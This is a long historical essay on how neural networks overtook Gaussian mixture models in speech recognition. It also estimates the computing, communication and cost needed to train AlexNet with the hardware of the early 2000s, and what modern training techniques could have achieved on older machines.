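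Early hybrids usually had one output for each sound, regardless of the sounds around it. *Context-Dependent Connectionist Probability Estimation*, a paper from the early 1990s, describes a hybrid that also took a neighbouring sound into account. On Resource Management, this hybrid made 28% fewer word errors on average than the same team's earlier one.

Tony Robinson at Cambridge University used a *recurrent network*, which feeds part of its output back in at the next frame to carry information forward from the start of the recording. It did well on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences that researchers use to measure the percentage of individual sounds a program gets wrong. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), list its error rate as 26.1%, between two GMM systems at 25.6% and 27.3%. The GMM system at 27.3% was published in 2009, some 15 years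 after Robinson's, so Robinson's system remained competitive on this test for a long time.

In 1998, a neural network hybrid fell well behind a GMM system on harder material. DARPA's evaluation that year used radio and television news, with music, telephone interviews and unfamiliar names. A consortium called SPRACH, which included Robinson's group and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, entered a hybrid that combined recurrent and ordinary networks. Systems were compared by *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998) reports error rates of 21.7% and 20.0% for the hybrid on the two halves of the test, and 14.2% and 13.5% for HTK, a GMM system also from Cambridge.

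*Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) reports that its hybrid system's error rate was about 30% higher than the best systems'. By Ellis's figures, it was about 50% higher than HTK's. But the hybrid was much simpler than its rivals, and a cut-down version ran in real time on an ordinary PC with a word error rate of about 27%.

### Bigger networks and more speech

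While preparing for that evaluation, the ICSI group ran what would now be called a scaling study. In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) trained plain networks with one hidden layer, a window of nine frames and 54 outputs, one for each kind of sound. They tested all 16 combinations of four hidden layer sizes (500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units) and four amounts of broadcast news (9.25, 18.5, 37 and 74 hours).

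The error rate kept falling as the network and its training data grew together. In a talk, Ellis (1998) reported a word error rate of 40% for a network with 200,000 weights and 4 million training frames, and 33% with four times as many of each. Ellis and Morgan found that when training time is limited, the best balance is about 25 training frames per weight. For the 16 million frames in 74 hours of speech, this ratio gives a network of about 640,000 weights.

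The group then doubled the size again for the evaluation. These results use a different method of preparing the sound, and the last column shows the error rate after combining the network with the recurrent system.

| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Training time | Word errors, alone | Word errors, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
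| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

Part of the last improvement came from more accurate training labels, which the group had produced with its earlier networks. The 21-day run involved about 10¹⁵ updates to individual weights, on chips that ICSI had helped design for this purpose. The recurrent network ran on other special hardware, whose memory limited it to 256 feedback units and about 80,000 weights.

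Ellis and Morgan wrote that they continued to be "surprised that such a simple system works as well as it does", but they saw diminishing returns for the largest networks. Doubling both the network and the data quadruples the arithmetic in each pass, so the next doubling would have taken about twelve weeks on the same machine. The group had also already used all the training speech in the official set.

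By November 2000, five of the six people who wrote the SPRACH paper had changed employers. Two had gone to Dragon Systems, a speech recognition company whose entry had beaten theirs in the evaluation. Neural networks remained in speech recognition, but their main practical use was to compute extra inputs for GMMs.

### What kept GMMs ahead

GMMs were much easier to train on many machines at once. The new centre of a cloud is the weighted sum of the frames assigned to that cloud, divided by their total weight. If one computer finds a sum of 600 with a weight of 300, and another finds 100 with a weight of 100, the new centre is 700/400 = 1.75, exactly what a single computer would have found. A neural network's parameters change after every small batch of examples, so each step depends on the one before, which makes the work harder to divide. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues still considered this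 difficulty the biggest disadvantage of neural networks.

GMMs could also adapt to a new speaker. In a method called *maximum likelihood linear regression*, the program takes a short stretch of the person's speech and moves the centres of the clouds to fit it:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = A\mu + b$$

Many Gaussians share the same $A$ and $b$, so the program can also adjust its model of sounds that the speaker hasn't yet made. This method doesn't work for a hybrid, which uses a neural network instead of Gaussians. The methods for adapting networks required further training by gradient descent, and SPRACH's system didn't adapt to speakers.

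Robinson and colleagues attribute much of their deficit to this. Ellis put the typical gain from adapting to speakers and correcting for differences between their voices at 10% to 20%. Cutting the hybrid's 21.7% error rate by 20% gives 17.4%, still well above HTK's 14.2%. Adaptation could therefore account for at most a little over half of the gap, so HTK must have had other advantages.

One of these was *discriminative training*. A GMM first learns to give the recorded sounds a high probability for the correct words. Discriminative training then adjusts it to make the correct words more probable than the alternatives, which was also the aim of the check reader's joint training. Neural networks had been trained this way from the start, so GMM researchers were adopting a strength of the competing method. The idea dates from 1986, but it took some time to produce large gains.

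Such refinements substantially improved a later IBM recognizer, which was trained on 50 hours of broadcast news. With GMMs that already used inputs adapted to each speaker, its word error rate was 24.8%. Two kinds of discriminative training reduced this to 19.6%, and shifting the Gaussians for each speaker reduced it to 18.8%. A neural network with a 20% error rate would have been much better than the first version but worse than the last.

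Even the standard description of the sound favoured GMMs. Engineers had designed it to give nearly independent numbers, because GMMs need them, and it left out detail that a network might have used. Researchers who put a network into an existing recognizer in the 1990s usually gave it these same numbers. When researchers later gave deep networks the simpler *filter-bank* values, the strengths of a set of frequency bands, the best error rate on TIMIT fell from 22.4% to 20.7%.

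Such advantages build on each other, so speech is a plausible case of lock-in. But researchers also had good reason to keep GMMs. They compared methods on shared tests, and GMM systems won the hard ones by a wide margin.

### From TIMIT to telephone calls

In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton tried deep networks on TIMIT. Their best network took 11 frames of speech as input. It had four hidden layers of 2,048 units, then a narrow layer of 128, and an output for each of 183 phonetic states. They pretrained the layers without labels, then trained the network with backpropagation. Each pass of backpropagation through the data took about 13 minutes on a graphics card.

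The network got 23.0% of the sounds wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result that Mohamed and colleagues listed. Adding a second hidden layer helped a lot, but layers beyond the fourth helped little. In a footnote, they mention that another system, published in 2006, had reported 21.48% on a larger test set and with a different set of sounds. That system was also built from neural networks, so networks may have been doing better before 2009 than the main comparison suggests.

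Results on TIMIT didn't settle whether neural networks were better than GMMs. At about the same time, researchers at IBM made a similar improvement with well-tuned GMMs, reaching an error rate of 21.7%. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes the first deep network as only slightly better than Microsoft's best system, which used neither approach. But Microsoft's researchers found that the two systems made very different mistakes, which encouraged them to continue with networks.

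The decisive result came from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations recorded in the early 1990s. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. Their network had seven hidden layers and predicted the GMM system's 9,304 triphone states directly. Hinton and colleagues give a breakdown:

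| Model | Hours of speech | Parameters | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | 309 | 29.4 million | 27.4% |
| One hidden layer, one frame | 309 | 43.6 million | 29.4% |
| One hidden layer, 11 frames | 309 | 45.1 million | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, 11 frames | 309 | 45.1 million | 19.6% |
| Same, with better labels and most weights removed | 309 | 15.2 million | 18.5% |
| GMM adapted to speakers, with several rounds of processing | 2,000 | 102.4 million | 18.6% |

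In the third row, a network with a single hidden layer, the basic design of the 1990s, beat the GMM once it had enough weights and predicted triphone states. The seven-layer network had the same number of weights, so its further gain of six percentage points came from depth.

The GMM with the 27.4% error rate didn't adapt to speakers, so it was not the strongest available. The GMM in the last row is a fairer comparison, and the deep network matched it after training on less than a sixth as much recorded speech.

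The 2012 paper by researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM compares deep networks with GMMs on five tasks, including Switchboard. The figures are word error rates, except those for Bing, which are percentages of sentences with a mistake.

| Task | Hours of speech for the network | GMM | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
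| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |

Google's GMM for voice input was trained on much more speech than the network. The smallest relative gain, about 7%, was on broadcast news, where the network was compared with IBM's heavily refined system. This suggests that the larger gains elsewhere came partly from weaker baselines, but the networks did better in every comparison. By 2013 the improvement on Switchboard had passed 40%, and Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, called it "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field.

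### What was new in 2011?

Pretraining was the newest idea and turned out to matter least, although it had made deep networks work when few people knew a simpler way. On TIMIT, six-layer networks had an error rate of 22.4% with pretraining and 23.4% when they started from random weights, which would still have beaten the earlier record. On Switchboard, pretraining improved results by less than one percentage point. Deng and colleagues concluded that it was unnecessary with a very large amount of labelled speech, as long as the random starting weights were of a suitable size.

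The hybrids of the 1990s also already used a window of neighbouring frames, and some took account of neighbouring sounds. Hinton and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to these two features, although adding layers helped more in their own Switchboard results. But the networks were now much larger. SPRACH's recurrent system distinguished 676 sounds in context, while the Switchboard network distinguished 9,304. With 2,048 units in the last hidden layer, its output layer alone needed 19 million weights, more than seven times as many as ICSI's largest network had in total.

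*Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) likewise describes the modern systems as "quite similar" to long-standing neural network approaches, but with more computing power, more data and better training tricks.

Researchers had also dropped some good ideas after trying them in an unhelpful form. Convolutional networks showed early promise in speech, but they shared weights across time, which helped little because the HMM already coped with fast and slow speech. Sharing weights across nearby frequencies works much better because it helps with differences between people's voices. Deng and colleagues think the early choice to share across time is probably why the field abandoned convolutional networks until around 2012. Researchers lost interest in recurrent networks because they were difficult to train, but by 2013 a version with several hidden layers had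 the best result on TIMIT.

Computing power explains the results on Switchboard and broadcast news better than more data does, because both sets of recordings came from the 1990s. At 100 frames per second, one pass through 309 hours of speech with 45 million weights takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ weight updates, five times as many as ICSI performed in its entire 21-day run. Ten passes on ICSI's machine would have taken nearly three years.

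The Bing network was much smaller. It had five hidden layers, 761 outputs and roughly 19 million weights, and it was trained on only 24 hours of speech. Ten passes would have taken ICSI's machine about five weeks, if its memory could have held the weights. That is not much longer than a run the group carried out in 1998, when it used the time to make a single hidden layer wider.

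## Could AlexNet have been trained in the early 2000s?

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards in five to six days. A hundred PCs from the early 2000s could have done the same arithmetic in about two months, and the fastest supercomputer of 2002 could have done it overnight. But the PCs would have spent more time exchanging results than calculating them, and these estimates exclude the year of trial runs that led to AlexNet. Researchers would also have needed 1.2 million labelled photographs before they could start.

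### Counting the operations

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) puts AlexNet's training at about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. To classify one photograph, the network performs about 0.725 billion multiplications and adds each product to a running sum, which makes 1.45 billion operations. Training on a photograph takes three times as many, because backpropagation multiplies at each weight twice more. AlexNet went through its 1.2 million images 90 times, so the total is

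$$3 \times 1.45 \times 10^9 \times 1.2 \times 10^6 \times 90 \approx 4.7 \times 10^{17}$$

The inputs are approximate. OpenAI rounds the multiplications to 0.75 billion, which would give 4.9 × 10¹⁷. LeCun's 2013 slides list 832 million, which would give 5.4 × 10¹⁷. Neither difference matters much for judging whether a computer was a hundred times too slow.

The training time provides a better check. Each of the two Nvidia GTX 580 cards could perform at most 1.58 trillion operations a second, so in five and a half days the pair could have done 1.5 × 10¹⁸. AlexNet's training needed 31% of that, which is close to the third of a graphics card's top speed that OpenAI found programs typically reach in its own work. Together, the two cards averaged about a trillion useful operations a second.

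### A hundred PCs

Advertised speeds are a poor guide to training, so a measurement is a better starting point. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard timed a PC with a 3 GHz Pentium 4 as it trained a two-layer network on MNIST. With 1,000 hidden units, the network had 794,000 weights and needed about 4.8 million operations per image, at six operations per weight. The PC processed 89 images a second with plain code and about 196 with Intel's library of fast mathematical routines. The faster rate is equivalent to 0.93 billion operations a second. The smaller networks in the same test ran at almost exactly a billion.

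A PC running a billion operations a second would have needed almost fifteen years to train AlexNet. A hundred such PCs would have needed 54 days if they could have divided the work perfectly.

*92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019) dates from 2000, though it went online in 2019. It describes training on a cluster of Pentium III PCs that cost 92 cents for each million operations a second. At that price, the equivalent of our hundred PCs would have cost $92,000. Training AlexNet would have used about 5% of their three-year working life, or roughly $4,600 of the purchase price. The abstract recommends networks with millions of weights and a similar number of training examples for problems such as face recognition, so at least one group was already thinking about networks on this scale.

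Computing at this price was new. Supercomputers cost about $1 million per billion operations a second in the early 1990s, according to the University of Kentucky, whose researchers built their own cheap PC clusters. At that rate, the same capacity would have cost about $100 million.

### The fastest computer in the world

The Earth Simulator, which the Japanese company NEC built for climate research, opened in March 2002 and led the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers until 2004. TOP500 lists its top speed as 41 trillion operations a second. On the standard test, which involves solving a huge set of equations, it reached 35.9 trillion. At that speed, it would have done AlexNet's arithmetic in 3.6 hours. AlexNet reached only a third of its graphics cards' top speed, and at the same fraction of the Earth Simulator's top speed, training would have taken about ten hours.

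The project cost 60 billion yen, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*. GridToday (2002) gives the price as $400 million. Over five years of constant use, that comes to about $9,100 an hour, so a ten-hour run would have cost roughly $90,000, nearly the price of the whole PC cluster. A vision researcher would also have had to persuade climate scientists to give up time on the machine.

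### Moving the gradients

The 54 days for the PC cluster include only arithmetic. AlexNet's weights changed after every 128 images, so training took about 844,000 steps. In each step, every PC would process one or two images and work out how each of the network's 60 million weights should change, a list of numbers called the *gradient*. The PCs would then have to add their gradients together before any could begin the next step.

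AlexNet's gradient takes up 240 megabytes at four bytes per number. The standard office network of the time, 100-megabit Ethernet, carried 12.5 megabytes a second, so sending one gradient would have taken 19 seconds. The arithmetic for each training step would have taken 5.6 seconds. Sending one gradient per step would have taken 188 days over 844,000 steps.

The real figure is higher, because every PC also needs the totals. In an efficient arrangement, each PC collects the numbers for a hundredth of the weights from all the others, adds them to its own and sends back the totals. Each PC then sends almost 480 megabytes per step, and all the exchanges together take about a year.

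One remedy is to change the weights less often. With 1,024 images per step instead of 128, the network would take an eighth as many steps, and the exchange would take 47 days. The amount of arithmetic would stay the same, but with fewer corrections the network might learn less from each pass through the data. *AI and compute* reports that diminishing returns from this kind of splitting still limited large training runs between 2014 and 2016, and that methods such as huge batches then raised the limit. Someone training the network in 2002 would have had to work out for themselves how large a batch they could use.

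AlexNet's design allows a neater way to split the training across a hundred PCs. Its five convolutional layers do about nine tenths of the arithmetic but contain at most 5% of the weights, because they reuse each weight at many positions in the image. Each PC could therefore keep its own copy of the convolutional layers and a hundredth of the weights in the other three layers. The gradients for those weights would never have to leave the PC that stored them.

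The PCs would have to exchange the outputs of units instead, which are much smaller. The last convolutional layer outputs 9,216 numbers per image, or 4.7 megabytes for a step of 128 images. Adding the outputs of the other layers, the errors sent back and the gradients of the convolutional layers brings the total each PC would send to roughly 40 megabytes per step, rather than 480. This would cut the time spent sending data from a year to about a month, and the whole run to about three months.

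A gigabit network would have been ten times faster than a 100-megabit one, but researchers at the University of Kentucky found that the network was becoming a relatively expensive part of a cluster as processors got cheaper. Machines can also send their changes without waiting for each other. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes how Google did this with a neural network of a billion connections, which it split across 1,000 machines and trained for three days.

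Communication between chips was a serious engineering problem, but not a fundamental limit. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calculated that with the best ways of dividing up a network, 16 million graphics cards of the model used to train AlexNet could have completed 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, about 200 million times the computation in AlexNet's training. The cards would have run at over 80% of the speed they could sustain and cost around $5 billion. Some of the inputs are guesses, and the calculation uses methods of dividing networks that researchers refined after 2012. A small group in 2002 would have had neither those methods nor software to carry them out.

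### Memory

Each PC would also have needed enough memory. AlexNet's training stored the weights, the gradient and a running average of past gradients, which took 240 megabytes each, or 720 in total. An ordinary PC in 2002 often had 256 or 512 megabytes. Dividing the large layers among the PCs would also solve this problem, since each PC would need less than 50 megabytes for its share. The Earth Simulator had 16 gigabytes in each of its 640 nodes, so it would have had enough memory.

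### The runs before the last one

The 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations cover only the final version of AlexNet. Hsu (2025), a historian at the Computer History Museum in California, describes the earlier work in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. In 2011, Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to train a convolutional network on ImageNet. Krizhevsky already had a program for training such networks on small images, and he extended it to use two graphics cards in a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. He then spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network until it beat its competitors.

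*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the computation used to train 123 important systems. It counted only the final training run for each, because researchers often don't report the others.

At five and a half days per run, Krizhevsky could have done at most 66 runs in a year. The hundred PCs would have needed almost ten years to do as many, even with instant communication between them. Matching his pace would have taken about 1,000 PCs, which would have cost $920,000 in 2000, and dividing each step among 1,000 machines would have been even harder than dividing it among a hundred. The Earth Simulator could have done all 66 runs in about four weeks.

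Krizhevsky probably completed far fewer than 66 full runs, since a researcher can stop a bad run after a day and settle many questions on smaller networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (Krizhevsky, April 2009) described a network with a single convolutional layer that learned to sort tiny colour photographs into ten categories. It took 20 minutes to train on a graphics card. His timings imply that training would have taken about two days on an ordinary processor, which is slow but bearable.

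But this small network got only 58% of the test images right, while the best other method he had tried got about 65%. Judging by that result alone, few people would have spent $92,000 on a much larger one. Sutskever believed performance would keep improving with more data, and someone in 2002 would have had to believe the same with less evidence.

### Graphics cards before CUDA

PCs already contained another kind of processor, the graphics card, which calculates the colours of many pixels at the same time. A neural network also consists of many similar calculations. High-end cards cost $200 to $500 in 2005, according to Steinkraus and colleagues, whose paper is a good record of how difficult the cards were to use.

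To train a network on a graphics card, researchers had to write the computation as a series of drawing operations. Steinkraus and colleagues stored the weights as images and wrote about twenty small programs called *shaders*, which the card ran once for every pixel it drew. The program for one pixel could not use the results of neighbouring pixels, so even adding up the inputs to a unit, one of the most basic steps in a neural network, took several rounds of drawing.

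Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the network with 1,000 hidden units 3.3 times as fast as the Pentium 4 running plain code. Intel's library had already made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as the Pentium using that library. The card performed roughly 1.4 billion operations a second, and at that rate training AlexNet would have taken more than ten years.

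A card from Nvidia's rival ATI ran up to seven times as fast as the plain code, but the network it trained had about twice the error rate. Training depends on the sum of many tiny changes to the weights, and the card calculated with 24-bit numbers, which have about five significant digits, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.5 left it at 0.5.

A year earlier, Oh and Jung's *GPU implementation of neural networks* (2004) had reported a much larger speedup, a factor of 20. But they used the card to run a network that finds text in images, not to train one. Running a network is easier to speed up because the weights stay fixed, so the card can process many inputs at once. Even so, preparing the data took up nearly nine tenths of the card's time.

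In 2006 Chellapilla, Puri and Simard ran convolutional networks on graphics cards. Their paper, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, explains how to rearrange the images so that each convolutional layer becomes one multiplication of two large tables of numbers. The networks ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast on the card as with ordinary code on a processor. The same rearrangement, together with a fast mathematical library, made them 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on the processor, so the card added only about a third more speed. Someone trying to train AlexNet in 2006 would therefore have gained more speed from better code than from a graphics card.

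### What changed in 2007

Nvidia released CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its graphics cards, in 2007. Ian Buck, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, had moved to Nvidia and led CUDA's development. Programmers no longer had to write their calculations as drawing operations. Thousands of small tasks could run at once, wait for one another and share a small amount of very fast memory. The cards had also become far more powerful.

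Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to pretrain deep networks without labels. Their graphics card had 240 small processors and one gigabyte of memory. It was 12 to 72 times as fast as a good dual-core processor, with the largest gains for the largest networks. Training a layer with 45 million weights on a million examples took about 29 minutes, compared with more than a day on the dual-core processor. Training a four-layer network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks.

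Raina and colleagues also listed four recent networks of this kind, three of them from papers that Hinton co-wrote, with between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights each. They attributed these small sizes partly to the weeks that larger networks took to train, which is direct evidence that slow computers were restricting what researchers tried before 2009.

Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, also considered convolutional networks too slow to train on ordinary processors with many high-resolution images. Using CUDA, they trained the networks about a hundred times faster. Krizhevsky reported speed-ups of 125 to 150 times for the convolutions, which took up most of the training time. He wrote that he had found no other program for the kind of convolution he needed, but that LeCun had told him students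 at the University of California, Irvine, claimed a similar speed-up.

| Year | Source | What the card did | Speed-up over a processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Oh and Jung | Ran a trained text detector | 20 |
| 2005 | Steinkraus and colleagues | Trained an ordinary two-layer network | 1.3 to 3.3 |
| 2006 | *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* | Trained and ran convolutional networks | 3.1 to 4.1 |
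| 2009 | Raina and colleagues | Pretrained layers without labels | 12 to 72 |
| 2009 | Krizhevsky | Convolutions only | 125 to 150 |
| 2010 | Cireşan and colleagues | Trained plain deep networks | About 40 |

These figures depend heavily on how well the researchers programmed the ordinary processor. Raina and colleagues compared their card with a processor running carefully tuned code, which is one reason their gains are smaller than Krizhevsky's.

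Krizhevsky's timings also allow a more direct estimate of computing speed. One of his tests applied 64 filters, each covering 8 by 8 pixels in three colours, at 1,024 positions on 128 images. The graphics card performed the 3.2 billion operations this required in 13.2 milliseconds, or about 244 billion a second. The ordinary processor performed about two billion a second, which is consistent with the estimate of one billion for a PC a few years older.

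A single graphics card from 2009, running at 244 billion operations a second, could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in 22 days. Memory would have been an inconvenience, since AlexNet was split across two cards with three gigabytes each. But some cards already had up to four gigabytes in 2009, and a researcher could also have split the network across several cards with less memory.

### How much computing did researchers use?

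Most researchers used far less computing than they could have bought. According to Sevilla and colleagues, the computation used to train important systems doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010. By 2010 the trend had reached only about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one Pentium 4 could have done in 56 hours. Two years later, AlexNet used more than 2,000 times as much.

This trend rests on only 19 systems and leaves out trial runs, so the gap between the computing power researchers used and what they had was smaller than it looks. Some groups also used much more than the trend suggests. The 21-day speech run at ICSI in 1998 involved about 10¹⁵ weight updates, or 6 × 10¹⁵ operations at six per update, about an eightieth of the computation used to train AlexNet. If runs like that one had grown at the usual rate, they would have matched AlexNet's training computation around 2010.

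Machine learning researchers were also slow to adopt graphics cards, though accounts differ on how slow. *AI and compute* describes their use in machine learning as uncommon before 2012, while Sevilla and colleagues say they were already common for training large models by 2010. Both may be right, because few people were training large models.

### Who could have afforded it?

The table compares two purchases. The first is enough hardware to train AlexNet once in about two months or less. The second is enough to match Krizhevsky's year of trial runs, at a trillion useful operations a second. The 2005 prices assume that computing kept getting cheaper by a factor of 1.5 a year after 2000.

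| Year | Hardware | One run | A year of trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Supercomputers | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 2000 | PCs | $92,000 | $920,000 |
| 2005 | PCs | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| 2009 | Graphics cards with CUDA | One card for 22 days | Four cards |
| 2012 | Graphics cards with CUDA | Two cards for 5 to 6 days | The same two cards |

AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $600 at Epoch AI's price of around $300 each, or $1,000 at the launch price of $500 each. In 2000 the same money bought about a thousandth of the computing speed. The figures for PCs leave out electricity, faster network connections and, above all, the salaries of the programmers needed to make a hundred or a thousand machines work together. They also assume AlexNet's original methods rather than the more efficient ones that researchers found later.

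In 2000 a well-funded university laboratory could have paid for one AlexNet training run, but only a large company or a government could reasonably have paid for a research programme. Microsoft was a plausible candidate, since its handwriting researchers already accepted training runs that could last three weeks or more. By 2005 an ordinary research grant could have covered one run, and the hardware for a full programme would have cost about an eighth of what CIFAR was spending each year on Hinton's group. From 2009 a doctoral student with a few graphics cards could have done the work alone.

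## What could more researchers have found on the computers of the time?

With more researchers, the field could have run more small experiments in the 1990s, but it could not easily have joined their workstations to run a very large one. The extra researchers would therefore have helped mainly if small experiments could reveal useful ideas.

### A 1989 network with modern training

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the digit-recognition network that LeCun's group had published in 1989, then improved it with techniques that researchers had discovered since. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training on all the images 23 times took three days on the original workstation. It took about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster, without using the graphics chip.

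Karpathy's copy is not exact, because the original images are probably lost and he had to guess some details of the design. He used digits from MNIST, shrunk to the same size. The 1989 network misread 5.0% of its 2,007 test digits, and his copy misread 4.1%. He then changed the training one step at a time, keeping the earlier changes. The last column of the table gives the estimated training time in 1989, based on the number of passes through the images.

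| Change | Passes | Test error | Time on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 4.09% | 3 days |
| Cross-entropy | 23 | 4.38% | 3 days |
| AdamW | 23 | 3.59% | 3 days |
| Shifted images | 60 | 2.19% | 8 days |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 1.59% | 10 days |

*Cross-entropy* measures the error by the probability the network gives to the right digit. With it, the network learned its training images perfectly but did slightly worse on new ones. *AdamW* adapts the step size to each weight. For the fourth row, Karpathy moved the training images by up to one pixel so that the network could not simply memorize them. *Dropout*, which has a similar purpose, switches off some units at random during training, in this case a quarter of the inputs to one layer.

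Together, the changes removed about 60% of the errors. If errors were independent across digits, the share of five-digit zip codes with at least one error would have fallen from 19% to 8%.

All of this could have been done on the computers of 1989. The network stayed the same size and classified digits just as quickly. Cross-entropy needs no extra computation, and AdamW stores only two more numbers per weight, about 20,000 in total. Shifting the images and adding dropout, which brought most of the improvement, needed longer training, but ten days of it was feasible (Karpathy's own estimate is almost 12).

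Finding the right combination would have taken much longer than training it once. Karpathy could test an idea in minutes and already knew which ideas had worked for others. Thirty experiments of ten days each would have occupied one workstation for most of a year, or ten workstations for a month. Ten researchers could have divided this work without a fast network between their machines, so it is a good example of what more attention to neural networks could have achieved.

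Enlarging the training set to 50,000 images also reduced the error, to 2.74% for the unmodified network and 1.25% with the modern techniques. Training the unmodified network on this larger set needed no new ideas, but the 100 passes through the data would have taken the 1989 workstation about three months.

After that, Karpathy ran out of improvements that needed little extra computation. Several other modern techniques did not improve such a small network, and he concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

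### Old fixes that few people used

Dropout dates from 2012 and the original version of AdamW from 2014, so a researcher in 1989 would have had to invent them. Other simple fixes had already been published but did not come into wide use for decades.

| Fix | In print by | Common in deep networks by |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified units, which output zero when their sum is negative | 1969 | About 2012 |
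| Random starting weights scaled to each unit's number of inputs | 1989 | About 2010 |
| Passing on the largest of several neighbouring outputs, not their average | 1990 | About 2010 |

Kunihiko Fukushima used rectified units in 1969, and LeCun's group scaled the starting weights of its 1989 network. Anyone with a working program could have tried these fixes in a few lines of code.

The results might have discouraged more researchers from continuing. Karpathy found that rectified units alone brought no substantial gain in the 1989 network, so a researcher who tested them on small images of digits would have had good reason to drop them. In the later experiment on Caltech-101 photographs, however, rectification and normalization together more than doubled the accuracy.

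### AlexNet for a forty-fourth of the computation

After 2012 many more people worked on image networks, and the savings they found give some idea of what had been missing. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of later networks on ImageNet. They counted the operations each one needed to match their own copy of AlexNet, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. (The contest entry scored higher because it averaged the answers of several networks.)

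| Network | Year | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet, first version | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did more arithmetic than AlexNet per pass over the training data, but reached AlexNet's accuracy in an eleventh as many passes. EfficientNet-b0 reached it in four passes instead of 90.

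Training EfficientNet-b0 to match AlexNet takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, 44 times fewer than AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷. A PC from 2002, at a billion operations a second, would have finished them in four months instead of fifteen years, and a hundred PCs would have needed 30 hours for the arithmetic. Because EfficientNet-b0 has only about five million weights, the PCs could also have exchanged their gradients over an ordinary office network in about a day and a half instead of a year, using 128 images per step. With the knowledge of 2019 and the labelled photographs, a small university group could have matched AlexNet in 2002 in under three days of computing.

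The factor of 44 is uncertain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the saving would be a factor of 30. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a later estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that the computation needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halves every 9 months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months. But the later estimate has a range of 4 to 25 months. At 25 months, the saving over seven years would be only about tenfold, and one PC would have taken a year and a half.

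### How large were the experiments behind the savings?

Researchers in 2002 did not have the knowledge of 2019, much of which came from people who trained networks on ImageNet with graphics cards. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, describes this kind of progress as having two stages. Researchers first use a great deal of computation to reach a new capability, and then learn to reach it with less. If that order is unavoidable, the 44-fold saving could not have come before something like AlexNet.

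It seems that more researchers could have found some of the savings in computation on the computers of the time. Hernandez and Brown found that lowering the step size smoothly rather than in sudden jumps often cut computation by a factor of two to four. Shrinking one later network to a size suited to AlexNet's level of accuracy cut it by a factor of 2.1. Neither idea depends on a large computer, although the best settings may.

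EfficientNet owes much of its advantage to architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs, and the factor of 44 leaves out the computation used in the search. But the search contributed only the last factor of 1.8, so people working by hand had already cut the computation needed by a factor of about 25.

It is less clear whether more researchers would have found *batch normalization*, which rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of each batch of images. Its inventors reported that it cut training steps 14-fold on a network more accurate than AlexNet, and Hernandez and Brown could not get ShuffleNet to learn without it. Any computer of the 1990s could have done the calculation. But Karpathy regards the technique as relevant only in networks much larger than the one from 1989, so a researcher with a small network would have had little reason to look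 for it.

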